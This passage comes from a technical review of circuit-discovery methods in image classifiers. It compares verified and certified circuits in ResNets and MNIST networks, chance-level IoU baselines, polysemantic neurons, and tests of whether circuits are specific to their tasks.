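The order of the datasets changes completely in the second experiment. The CIFAR-10 residual network had the smallest circuits relative to its size in the first experiment, but now has the largest. Its proved circuits keep 91% of its filters, compared with 72% for GTSRB and 68% for TaxiNet. MNIST's keep 50% of the neurons if the network is counted as having 34, or 55% if 31.

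The patching-robust circuits have far more filters than the input-robust ones, but this may be due to the tolerance, the main setting that changed between the two experiments, rather than to patching robustness. The circuits found with zeros grew just as much, from 16.47 filters to 65.1, and the search for them does not use the patching region. In both experiments, that search sets everything outside the circuit to zero and checks the circuit on the three original pictures.

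| Dataset | Tolerance, first experiment | Size with zeros | Tolerance, second experiment | Size with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 16.47 | 0.1 | 65.07 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 12.56 | 0.5 | 19.96 |
| GTSRB | 5.0 | 28.91 | 2.0 | 32.65 |
| TaxiNet | 0.92 | 5.77 | 0.92 | 5.78 |

Circuits stayed the same size where the tolerance was unchanged and grew where it became stricter. CIFAR-10 had by far the largest change, a factor of 20. The MNIST sweep also fits this pattern, since at a tolerance of 0.5 the first experiment gave 19.72 neurons, almost the same as the 19.96 in the second. Hadad and colleagues do not discuss the jump on CIFAR-10 and did not vary the tolerance on that dataset, so they have no direct test of this explanation. Their settings still make the tolerance by far the most likely cause.

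The patching guarantee can make circuits smaller, probably because it lets the search discard neurons whose contribution is nearly constant. On MNIST, proved circuits had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zero patching. At half the radius, proved circuits had only 11.3. At a radius of 0.050, they grew to 23.2 neurons, and almost none of the circuits found with zero or mean patching remained robust.

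The robustness figures for CIFAR-10 are also less certain, because 31 of the 100 cases are unresolved and the 46.4% for zero patching covers only the other 69. The true share of robust circuits would be 32% if all the unresolved circuits failed and 63% if they all passed. For mean patching, the range is 23% to 54%. The ranges overlap so much that the results do not establish which patching method gives more robust circuits on CIFAR-10.

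### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

To measure the effect of the dataset, researchers would have to train the same network design in the same way on each dataset, then use the same components, patching values, radius and number of pictures per circuit. *VeriX* came close to this in a study of the pixels behind a network's output. It used three network designs on MNIST, TaxiNet and GTSRB, adjusting them only where the task required it, and set the radius to 3% throughout. A single check on the convolutional design took 0.48 seconds on average for MNIST, 1.57 for GTSRB and 2.61 for TaxiNet. On the smaller of two fully connected designs, a check took 0.091 seconds for GTSRB and 0.020 for TaxiNet, so the order of these two datasets depended on the design. A comparison of circuit sizes would therefore also need several designs, and several training runs of each, because a single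 run cannot separate the effect of the dataset from random variation in training.

The tolerance needs to scale with the outputs rather than stay fixed. For classifiers, the criterion based on half the winning class's lead does this, since the lead is calculated for each image. Regression has no winning class, so a tolerance for TaxiNet would need another reference point, such as a fixed share of the change in output when every filter is removed.

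Researchers could use existing verification benchmarks to test some of the other factors separately. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) includes two CIFAR-10 networks with the same three residual blocks but adversarial training of different strengths. Comparing their circuits would show how much training contributes to input robustness. The effect of depth is harder to isolate because ResNet2b's four-block counterpart, which had the same type of training, is much harder to verify. Bak and colleagues report that, with pixel changes of up to 1/255, a simple bounding method proved that the label was correct and stable on 57.16% of pictures for ResNet2b but only 23.28% for the deeper network. If the search found larger circuits in the deeper network, unfinished proofs could be the reason.

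*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes two networks with eight residual blocks for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and images the same size as CIFAR-10's. The larger network is almost identical to ResNet18. Training a matching network on CIFAR-10 would allow a comparison between 10 and 100 classes in a realistic residual design, if verifiers could handle networks of that size. None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of skip connections, which would require training the same network with and without them on the same images.

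*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which studies language models, recommends testing circuits at a series of sizes fixed in advance, including an empty circuit as a control, and measuring agreement separately on examples that the model gets right and wrong. Plotting agreement against circuit size would show whether one dataset needs more filters at every level of agreement or only at the chosen tolerance. The circuits of Hadad and colleagues don't cover any examples that the model gets wrong.

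*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the type of input while using the same number of examples for every circuit within a model. It also drew three independent sets of examples for each type to measure how much circuits change when the type stays the same. The CIFAR-10 experiment already has ten sets of pictures per class, so reporting circuit sizes for each class would be enough to show how much of the spread comes from the classes and how much from the choice of pictures.

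## How circuits change when the example images change

Changing the example pictures can change which filters a circuit contains and how many. In a top-K search, replacing a few pictures shifts the scores slightly, which can move a component across the cut-off. Anani and colleagues built a second procedure around the top-K search to find the channels that stay in the circuit despite such changes. Their robustness guarantee covers edits to the set of example pictures but not changes to pixels, which Hadad and colleagues' proofs address.

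### Why one swapped picture can matter

Suppose a layer has three channels, which respond to dials, wrists and numerals, and a search for a "digital watch" circuit keeps the two channels with the highest mean activation. The concept dataset has three photographs, two of a watch on a wrist and one of a watch on a table. Now suppose someone replaces one of the wrist photographs with a second table photograph.

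| Channel | Watch on a wrist | Watch on a table | Average before the swap | Average after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrist | 5 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Numerals | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The circuit contains the dial and wrist channels before the swap and the dial and numeral channels after it, so the two circuits have an IoU of only 1/3. The network did not change, and both sets of photographs are reasonable examples of digital watches.

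Each image has less influence in a larger dataset, but real layers have hundreds or thousands of channels, and many can lie close to the cut-off. Anani and colleagues note that earlier work found a similar problem in language models, whose circuits can change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts.

### Deleting pictures at random and counting votes

Nobody can run the search on every possible edited dataset. Anani and colleagues use random deletion instead:

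1. Take 50 pictures of one class from ImageNet's validation set.
2. Delete each picture with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20.
3. Run an ordinary top-K search on the remaining pictures.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 1,000 circuits, and count how many of them contain each channel.
5. Label a channel "in" if it is in nearly all the circuits, "out" if it is in almost none, and "abstain" otherwise.

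If p_c is the probability that a circuit found this way contains channel c, and τ is a threshold of at least 0.5, the rule is

- in, if p_c > τ
- out, if 1 − p_c > τ
- abstain, in all other cases.

The default threshold is 0.95. The certified circuit contains only the "in" channels, so a test of the circuit zeroes both the "abstain" and "out" channels.

In the watch example, the dial channel is in every circuit. Excluding runs that delete all three photographs, the wrist channel is in 57% of circuits before the swap and 18% after it, while the numeral channel rises from 43% to 82%. The procedure abstains on the wrist and numeral channels both before and after the swap, so the certified circuit contains only the dial channel. This circuit is stable, but it omits the numerals, which help to identify a digital watch.

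The true value of p_c is unknown, so the procedure estimates it. It uses a first batch of runs to guess whether each channel is in or out, then tests that guess on a fresh batch of 1,000 runs. Because it tests 3,840 channels at once, it applies a statistical correction that limits the chance of even one wrong certificate to 0.1%. With this correction, a channel must be in at least 982 of the 1,000 circuits, rather than 951, to count as "in".

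A thousand separate searches would take about 17 minutes per class. But a channel's score on one picture does not depend on which other pictures remain, so the program can compute each score once and reuse it. All thousand searches then take 2.4 seconds, compared with one second for a single search.

### From votes to a number of edits

An edit adds, removes or replaces one picture. The number of edits that the guarantee covers, called the certified radius, is

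r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

where p_del is the probability of deleting a picture and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6,

log(0.55) / log(0.6) = (−0.598) / (−0.511) = 1.17

so the radius is 1.

The formula follows from a worst-case count. Suppose someone replaces one picture. In 60% of runs, random deletion removes that picture anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. At worst, the channel drops out of the circuit in all the other 40%. If it was in more than 95% of circuits before, it is still in more than 55%, which is a majority. With two replacements, random deletion removes both pictures in only 36% of runs. The channel could then fall to 95 − 64 = 31%, so a majority is no longer certain. In general, r edits leave a share of at least

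τ − (1 − p_del^r)

and requiring this to be at least one half gives the formula.

A stricter threshold would not increase the radius at this deletion rate, because even a channel that appears in every circuit would have a radius of log(0.5)/log(0.6) = 1.36, which also rounds down to 1. Covering more edits requires deleting more pictures per run. At τ = 0.95, a deletion rate of 0.95 gives a radius of 11, and a rate of 0.99 gives 59.

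### What the guarantee leaves open

In a summary for general readers on the paper's 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) listing, Anani and colleagues write that the selected circuit "will not change under a bounded number of dataset edits". They prove only that an "in" channel keeps its majority, but a channel needs more than a majority to be in the certified circuit. After one edit, a channel's share could fall from 99% to 59%, and a new run of the procedure would abstain on it. A channel with 90% before the edit could rise above the threshold and join the circuit. The proof does rule out an "in" channel becoming "out", or the reverse.

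A stable channel can also be the wrong one. If 48 of the 50 watch photographs show a wrist, a wrist channel could appear in nearly every circuit, and the procedure would certify it. Replacing one photograph would not reveal the mistake. Anani and colleagues warn that the guarantee holds only for a particular concept dataset and a particular kind of change.

### Results on ResNet101

The main experiment used 100 ImageNet classes. The baseline was a single top-K search with the relevance score. Both methods chose among the same 3,840 channels and zeroed the rest after the addition at the end of each stage. All the circuits come from ordinary ImageNet pictures, and the other four datasets test how well those circuits work on different kinds of pictures.

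| Test pictures | Full network | Baseline accuracy | Certified accuracy | Baseline size | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.700 | 0.336 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.400 | 0.342 |
| OOD-CV | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.400 | 0.269 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.700 | 0.416 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.700 | 0.417 |

Accuracy here is circuit-class accuracy, and size is the fraction of the 3,840 channels. On ImageNet, the baseline keeps about 2,690 channels and the certified circuit about 1,290. (The second count is approximate, because 0.336 is an average over four stages of different widths.)

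OOD-CV shows objects in unusual surroundings, poses and weather. It covers only six classes, and the baseline's 0.73 has an uncertainty of 0.11. ImageNet-C consists of artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures, and Anani and colleagues used only one corruption, a mild defocus blur. The blurred pictures come from the same validation set, so they are presumably copies of the ones used to find the circuits.

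Each row gives the circuit size with the highest accuracy on that row's pictures, so a size chosen before seeing the shifted pictures might give lower accuracy.

It is also unclear which classes the table covers. Anani and colleagues say they chose 100 classes at random and used the same ones for every dataset except OOD-CV. But ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O each cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a random 100 would include about 20 of the classes in each dataset. They must have chosen the 100 from a shorter list or tested fewer classes on those two datasets.

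### Where the gain comes from

Anani and colleagues argue that abstaining removes channels that respond to incidental things. In their digital watch example, the certified channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the channels the procedure abstains on respond to hands and wrists. The certified circuit for this class was 34% smaller than the baseline and 26% more accurate. The evidence for what the channels respond to is visual and comes from selected classes.

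To check whether averaging over many runs would be enough, they also built circuits by majority vote, keeping every channel that was in more than half of the 1,000 circuits. These did better than the baseline but clearly worse than the certified circuits on all five datasets, so the high threshold matters as well as the repetition.

The choice of score matters even more.

| Test pictures | Activation, baseline | Activation, certified | Rank, baseline | Rank, certified |
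|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| OOD-CV | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

With activation and rank scores, certification adds one or two points on ordinary pictures, compared with 12 for relevance. On ImageNet-A, certified activation circuits reach 0.36, while certified relevance circuits reach 0.94 with the same certificate. Stability under edits is therefore not enough to produce the main results. Activation and rank measure how active a channel is, while relevance also uses gradients, which can favour channels that raise the target class's score.

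Certification also changes how the circuit is spread over the network. The baseline keeps the same fraction of channels in every stage, but the procedure can abstain on more channels in one stage than in another. Some of the gain may come from this difference. A baseline with as many channels in each stage as the certified circuit would show how much.

Circuits in ResNet50 follow the same pattern as those in ResNet101: the certified ones reach a higher peak accuracy at a smaller size. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, however, the best accuracies of the two methods differ by at most about two points. This could be due to the network's design or to what was zeroed. Anani and colleagues zeroed channels of the residual stream itself in the ResNets, but in the transformer they zeroed the output of each MLP before it was added to the stream, so the stream still carried everything else forward.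 Repeating the ResNet experiment with branch outputs would separate the two explanations.

### More edits need more pictures

One edit in 50 pictures is a small change, so Anani and colleagues also tested radii of up to 59 on ResNet101. With 50 pictures per class, accuracy fell noticeably at radii of 11 and 59. A deletion rate of 0.99 leaves an average of half a picture out of 50 in each run, and about 61% of runs have none. With 1,000 pictures, the same rate leaves about ten per run, and circuits with a radius of 59 beat the baseline on all five datasets.

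In another test, they fixed the size at 0.60 and varied the radius. With 50 pictures, accuracy dropped sharply beyond a radius of about 3, and the share of channels on which the procedure abstained rose to 50–75%. With 100 pictures, accuracy stayed close to the baseline up to a radius of 5. With 500, accuracy was stable up to 11, the largest radius in this test, and the procedure abstained on fewer than 30% of channels.

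The number of edits can grow with the dataset, but they can still replace only a small fraction of the pictures, 2% for one edit in 50 and just under 6% for 59 in 1,000. A guarantee for 59 edits would not cover a new set of 1,000 photographs of the same class.

### A score that only counts pictures of the class

Circuit-class accuracy cannot detect a circuit that gives the same answer to every picture. Anani and colleagues report no test in which a class's circuit receives ordinary pictures of other classes. To choose the circuit for their test, a researcher has to know what the picture shows.

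Removing channels can easily push a circuit towards such a constant answer. Suppose the last stage has a dial channel and a spoke channel, and the final layer computes

watch = 2 × dial − 2 × spokes

bicycle = 0.5 × dial + 3 × spokes

On a picture of a bicycle, the spoke channel has a value of 4, and the round wheels raise the dial channel to 1. The full network computes −6 for "watch" and 12.5 for "bicycle". The watch circuit keeps only the dial channel, so it computes 2 for "watch" and 0.5 for "bicycle" and labels the bicycle a watch. It lacks the spoke channel, which lowers the "watch" score and raises the "bicycle" score in the full network. The circuit would still label every watch correctly, so its circuit-class accuracy would be perfect.

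The results on ImageNet-A suggest that something like this may be happening. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built that dataset for *Natural Adversarial Examples* by collecting photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and running them through two ResNet50s. They discarded a photograph if either network labelled it correctly in any of ten crops or gave its true class more than 15% confidence. For dragonflies, this left 8,925 of 81,413 photographs. They then limited how often the same mistake could occur and chose the final pictures by hand, keeping 80 dragonflies. Other networks tend to fail on the same pictures, which is why the full ResNet101 scores only 0.07.

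A faithful circuit should also fail on the pictures that the full network gets wrong. The certified circuits score 0.94, so they disagree with the full network on at least 87% of the pictures, giving the right label where it gives a wrong one. The conflict is even more direct for ResNet50. The dataset excludes pictures that networks of this design labelled correctly, so a faithful circuit in a similar ResNet50 should score close to zero.

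The same subtraction gives an upper limit on agreement for every row of the ResNet101 results.

| Test pictures | Baseline agrees on at most | Certified circuit agrees on at most |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95% | 83% |
| ImageNet-A | 47% | 13% |
| OOD-CV | 47% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 85% | 65% |
| ImageNet-O | 88% | 83% |

The table shows that the certified circuits' higher accuracy comes from disagreeing with the network. It does not prove that they are less faithful than the baseline, because the actual agreement could be lower. Anani and colleagues describe their measure as testing whether the circuit preserves the model's predictions, but it does not test this when the model is wrong.

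The test is probably much easier than classification, because the choice of circuit already reveals the correct label. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students labelled about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, and zeroing two-thirds of a network's channels is unlikely to turn a classifier with 7% accuracy into one that outperforms people.

A more favourable reading is that the full network may detect the dragonfly in a difficult photograph but give more weight to a misleading background, and the circuit may work because it removes the background's influence. Hendrycks and colleagues observed similar errors, such as networks associating hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. If this reading is right, the dragonfly circuit should predict "dragonfly" much less often on pictures without one. To check this directly, one could run all 100 circuits on every picture and count how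 often each predicts its own class when the picture shows something else.

### Pictures with no correct label

ImageNet-O comes closer to such a check than the other datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues built it to test whether classifiers become less confident when a picture shows none of their classes. They took the larger ImageNet-22K collection, removed the 1,000 classes that standard classifiers are trained to recognize, and kept pictures that a ResNet50 confidently assigned to one of those classes. One example is *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which looks similar to "triceratops", one of the 1,000 classes. None of the 1,000 labels is correct for these pictures, so Hendrycks and colleagues measure how well a network's confidence separates them from ordinary ones instead of measuring accuracy.

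Anani and colleagues nevertheless report an accuracy of 0.81 for the full ResNet101 and 0.98 for the certified circuits. They say the pictures show objects outside the label set but do not say what counts as a correct answer. The most likely possibility is the wrong label that the ResNet50 predicted. If so, the triceratops circuit would be scored as correct when it labels a *Tyrannosaurus* a triceratops. The accuracies would then mean that ResNet101 usually repeats the ResNet50's mistake and that the circuits almost always do.

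On that interpretation, a higher ImageNet-O score is worse, because it would be evidence that the circuits predict their own class even when the object is absent. That evidence would cover only images that a ResNet50 already misclassifies, so we still wouldn't know how the circuits behave on ordinary images of other classes.

### Searching again on shifted pictures

Anani and colleagues also ran the search separately on each shifted dataset and compared the new circuits with the ImageNet ones. This tests whether the same channels return, so the criticism of circuit-class accuracy does not apply to it directly. Certified circuits had a higher median IoU than the baseline and varied less between classes. The improvement was largest on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-O, results varied widely for both methods. They present the IoUs as box plots and do not list the medians.

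Some of the improvement follows from the method's design, because abstaining removes the channels most likely to differ between two searches. The overlap also needs to be compared with the level expected by chance, which depends on circuit size. Two random circuits that each keep 70% of the channels have an IoU of about 0.54, while two that each keep 34% have an IoU of about 0.20. The comparison used the circuit size at which certification improved accuracy the most, so the result may not be typical of other sizes.

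The group suggests that the circuits for some classes may reorganise on ImageNet-O's unfamiliar objects. A simpler explanation is the small number of pictures. ImageNet-O has 2,000 for 200 classes, or about ten each, and a deletion rate of 0.6 leaves only four per run. The pictures also show different objects from those in the original class, so there is little reason to expect the same circuit.

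A second stability test gave much higher numbers but measured only the effect of the random deletions. Anani and colleagues repeated the certification 40 times on the same pictures, with different random deletions each time. The mean IoU between repeats was 0.973 over 100 classes, and no pair fell below 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. This shows that 1,000 runs are enough to make the random deletion a minor source of error, but it doesn't show how stable the circuits are on new pictures. The ordinary top-K search has no random step, so it would return the identical circuit every time in this test.

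Even a low IoU would not prove that the network recognises the class differently on the shifted pictures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that 75 circuits from five Pythia language models differed in structure but worked on one another's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

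## Filters shared by several circuits

Two circuits can share a filter for several reasons. The filter may detect something that two classes have in common, such as fur in pictures of cats and dogs. It may respond to two unrelated things, each important for one of the classes. Or both circuits may be for the same class, and two search methods may have picked the same filter. Researchers usually measure these overlaps with intersection over union (IoU), which also rises when the circuits are larger.

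### The overlap that chance produces

Suppose a layer has ten filters. One circuit keeps everything except filters 1 and 2, and another keeps everything except filters 3 and 4. They share six of the ten filters, so their IoU is 0.6. Two much smaller circuits, one with filters 1 and 2 and the other with filters 2 and 3, share one of the three filters they use between them, so their IoU is 0.33.

The small circuits overlap more than twice as much as chance would predict, and the large ones overlap less than chance. The large circuits still look more alike because larger sets overlap more by chance. Two random sets of eight filters have an average IoU of 0.67, compared with 0.14 for two random sets of two.

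In a large network, if two circuits keep random fractions p and q of the components, the expected IoU is about

pq / (p + q − pq)

| Each circuit keeps | IoU expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.82 |

In the patching experiment by Hadad and colleagues, the ResNet2b circuits found with zeros kept an average of 65.1 of 72 filters, and the proved circuits kept 65.6. Any two circuits of those sizes have an IoU of at least 0.81, and choosing the filters at random gives 0.83, so an IoU of 0.85 would be almost no evidence about whether the two searches agree.

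The formula assumes that every component is equally likely to be in a circuit, which is often wrong. Suppose every circuit in ResNet2b keeps all 8 filters of the first convolution and a random 8 of the other 64. The formula gives an IoU of 0.13 for circuits of 16 filters. But two such circuits share all 8 filters of the first convolution and, on average, one other filter, so their IoU is about 0.39. A fair baseline uses random circuits with the same number of filters in each layer as the real ones.

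### Circuits for different classes

An early study of sharing, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked at individual weights. The group froze a trained network and learned a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. Weight i has a probability of being kept,

σ(lᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ))

which starts at 0.9. At each step, the program draws a mask from these probabilities, runs the masked network on part of its original task, and adjusts the numbers lᵢ to reduce

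task error + α Σ lᵢ

The second term pushes every probability down, with a strength set by α, so a weight is likely to survive only if the task needs it. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

Because the probabilities change together, this method can keep one of two redundant detectors when scoring them separately might discard both. But choosing which weights to delete is a kind of training, so a mask could produce the right answers through a computation that the full network does not rely on.

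Csordás and colleagues found that some sets of weights in convolutional image classifiers were responsible for single classes. Deleting one of these sets greatly reduced accuracy on its class. The result surprised them because people generally expect such networks to depend heavily on features that many classes share. They also used the damaged networks' mistakes to identify classes that rely on similar features.

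They chose weights over whole units because two functions can share a unit without sharing any of the weights that do the computing. A unit can just pass signals along. In ResNet2b, each filter in block 2 has 16 kernels. If a cat circuit uses kernels 1 to 4 of one filter and a truck circuit uses kernels 9 to 12, the two circuits share the filter but none of its kernels. An identity skip has no weights and passes its input along unchanged. Two class circuits could both need the same residual stream channel but depend on different branches to write to it.

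Overlap can also be a poor measure of similarity when two tasks use different numbers of weights. Csordás and colleagues studied a network that added or multiplied two numbers, depending on an extra input. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication used every addition weight, the intersection over union (IoU) would be only 1/3.8, or about 0.26. They therefore also report intersection over minimum (IoMin), which divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller set and would be 1 in this case.

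In the other experiment, a network computed two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. Both sums were the same task, but their masks shared few weights. In a feedforward network, deleting the weights for the first sum reduced accuracy on it to 20%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the tasks are. In an image classifier, every class uses the same input pixels, so circuits for unrelated classes may share many early filters for that reason alone.

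Żukowska and colleagues compared class circuits in CLIP's vision transformer, using connections instead of weights or filters. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared more connections with each other than with the circuits for revolvers or tench, a kind of fish. The revolver circuit was most similar to the circuits for rifles and assault rifles. Circuit size alone is unlikely to explain this pattern, because the largest circuits would then tend to be similar to both the corgi and revolver circuits.

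The baseline for these overlaps is the overlap between two circuits for the same class. Żukowska and colleagues searched for each class's circuit 20 times, with a different sample of 128 pictures each time, and the IoU between repeats was only 0.6–0.8. When they compared only the connections that appeared in all 20 runs, dog breeds still shared far more of them with one another than with unrelated classes, so the similarity does not come only from connections that vary between runs.

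They also searched for circuits that distinguish between two classes. Most of the connections in these circuits were also in the circuits for both individual classes. They take this as evidence that the network reuses the same pathways. This evidence is weaker, because they counted a connection as belonging to a class if it appeared in any run for that class. Combining the runs makes each class's set larger than a single circuit, so more connections count as shared.

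### Filters that respond to unrelated things

A filter that appears in both a dog circuit and a maze circuit may not detect anything that dogs and mazes have in common. *PURE* has a neuron of this kind as its main example. The images that activate the neuron most strongly include hairy dogs and mazes, and the method splits it into two "virtual" neurons, one for dogs and one for mazes.

The scores for how much each lower-layer neuron contributed come from a partial backward pass, which begins at the neuron instead of at the network's output. For two pictures of each kind, they might look like this, with invented numbers:

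| Picture | Fur detector | Snout detector | Line detector | Corner detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Maze 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The program then groups the pictures by k-means clustering. It picks k starting points, assigns each picture to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its pictures, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. With k = 2, it puts the dogs in one group, with average scores of 4.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0, and the mazes in the other, with 0.5, 0, 4.5 and 4. Each group's averages describe the lower-layer circuit of one virtual neuron.

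Grouping pictures by what caused the activation is more informative than grouping them by appearance, because two pictures can look different and still activate a neuron through the same detectors. But k-means always returns the number of groups the researcher requests, so finding two groups is not evidence that a neuron has two meanings. If the neuron responded only to dogs, k = 2 would still split the pictures, perhaps into close-ups and full bodies. To support two meanings, the groups have to be far apart compared with the spread within each one, and removing one group's lower-layer neurons should mainly affect that group's pictures. Hamblin's group ran a test of this kind on AlexNet when they separated terrier faces from metal cylinders.

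In a residual stream, the result could also depend on how far back the scores go. Suppose one meaning reaches a channel through the skip and the other through the branch, as can happen in the channels that Longon classed as "mix". If the scores go back one block, most of the credit for pictures with the first meaning will go to the same channel in the previous block, while the credit for pictures with the second will go to the channels that the branch uses, so the two groups will separate easily. But if both meanings were already in the channel before that block, the credit for both groups will go to the same earlier channel, and they will look alike. The backward pass would then have to continue to the blocks that added the two meanings.

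Żukowska and colleagues later argued that circuits of connections can separate the contributions of a polysemantic neuron, but the smallest units in their own circuits are whole attention heads and MLPs, so those circuits do not test the claim. Kernel circuits in a ResNet would test it better.

### Two searches for the same behaviour

If two methods look for the same behaviour and find the same filters, the result is less likely to be an artifact of either method. For ResNet2b, the direct evidence is the pair of bird circuits from Hadad and colleagues. Their drawing marks in green the filters that only the proved circuit contains. The first convolution has three shared filters and one extra, so the IoU for that layer is 0.75. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if three filters and then four were chosen at random from the layer's eight, the larger set would contain the smaller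 one in one case out of 14.

The researchers did not report an average overlap (IoU) for ResNet2b. In the experiment with changed pixels, sampled circuits averaged 16.5 filters and proved circuits averaged 19.2. If the filters were chosen at random, the IoU would be about 0.14. If every sampled filter were also in the proved circuit, it would be about 0.86. The true value could be between these two or below 0.14.

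Hadad and colleagues did their systematic comparison on their MNIST digit network, which has no convolutions or skip connections. They compared 100 pairs of sampled and proved circuits at each of several radii of pixel change. They report that at a radius of 0.005, both IoU and the Dice coefficient (twice the number of shared components, divided by the sum of the two circuit sizes) are about 0.9, and that IoU drops towards 0.5 as the radius grows to 0.05.

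The IoUs of 0.78 and 0.43 calculated from their average counts only partly fit this. At the smaller radius, the same counts give a Dice coefficient of 0.88, which is closer to the figure of 0.9 than the IoU is. Averaging the IoUs of individual pairs can give a somewhat higher number than calculating one from average counts, which may explain the rest of the gap.

| Radius | IoU | Highest IoU these sizes allow | IoU by chance | Share of the sampled circuit in the proved one |
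|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 94% |
| 0.050 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 99% |

All values in the table are calculated from average counts in a network of 34 neurons. At the larger radius, the IoU is almost as high as the circuit sizes allow. The proved circuit has grown, but the two searches still give consistent results about which neurons matter for the original pictures. A random set the size of the proved circuit would contain 85% of the sampled circuit, so the 99% in the table is less striking than it seems.

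The chance level at the smaller radius is also too low, because it treats the nine removable output neurons like all the others. If both circuits contain the true-class output and their other neurons are drawn at random from the 24 hidden neurons, the IoU is about 0.38. The observed 0.78 is still about twice that.

Even so, the two searches compared here are versions of the same method and differ only in how strictly they check each removal. Methods that work differently can agree much less. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two ways of scoring attention heads and MLPs in language models: EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path between a normal prompt and an altered one, and RelP, which uses relevance propagation. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods had an average IoU of only 0.23. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had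 an average IoU of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

### Does removing one class's circuit harm the others?

Overlap only counts shared components, so to find out whether a circuit is specific to its task, researchers can remove it and check which other tasks suffer. Li and Subramani did this for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. They scored components on 1,000 prompts per task and defined the task's circuit as the components in the top 10% by score for at least half the prompts. They then set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

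Their specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when they remove its own circuit, minus the average drop when they remove the circuits of the other five tasks.

| Components | Scoring method | Specificity gap | Median share of one prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | RelP | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
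| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

For circuits of attention heads and MLPs, removing another task's circuit did about as much harm as removing the task's own. These circuits still usually passed a standard test of necessity, because removing them did more harm than removing random components of the same types. Passing that test therefore doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next.

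The small number of components partly explains the overlap. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Each model has 234 components, including 26 MLPs. Any two circuits of 23 MLPs must therefore share at least 20 of them, for an IoU of at least 0.77, whatever the tasks are.

Excluding the shared components may not leave a circuit that is specific to its task. Li and Subramani removed only the heads and MLPs that were in one task's circuit but not in another's, and this usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy, compared with 25% for the other tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, they also built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at a time. These circuits were about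 as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

It is hard to predict which result a ResNet would resemble. A filter is a single detector, like a neuron, but ResNet101 has only 3,840 channels at the four points where Anani's group searched for circuits. The language models have at least 229,376 neurons. The closest result in a convolutional network comes from an edge-pruning test by Rajaram's group. Cutting a concept's circuit lowered accuracy only on the classes that contain the concept, but that network had no skip connections.

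The full test has not been run on vision transformers. Żukowska and colleagues used a benchmark in which words for dangerous objects, such as weapons, appear in captions for harmless pictures. CLIP picked a manipulated caption for 11.68% of the pictures. Weakening the activations linked to danger along the circuits for assault rifles, revolvers and rifles reduced this to 5.15%, 5.69% and 4.86% respectively. Doing the same along random connections reduced it to about 9%. The reductions were similar for the three weapon circuits, as one would expect if they share a pathway. But the experiment did not include a circuit for an unrelated class, such as corgis, so it doesn't show that the effect is specific to weapon circuits.

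A ResNet experiment could use the 100 ImageNet classes that Anani's group studied. Researchers would find a circuit for each class, remove one circuit at a time, and measure accuracy on new pictures of all 100 classes. The full 100 × 100 table of results would be more useful than the average gap. For example, accuracy on cats might fall by 60 points without the cat circuit, 55 without the dog circuit and 20 without the truck circuit. The gap between the first drop and the average of the other two is 60 − 37.5 = 22.5 points, but most of the sharing is with dogs, which may reflect features the two animals have in common.

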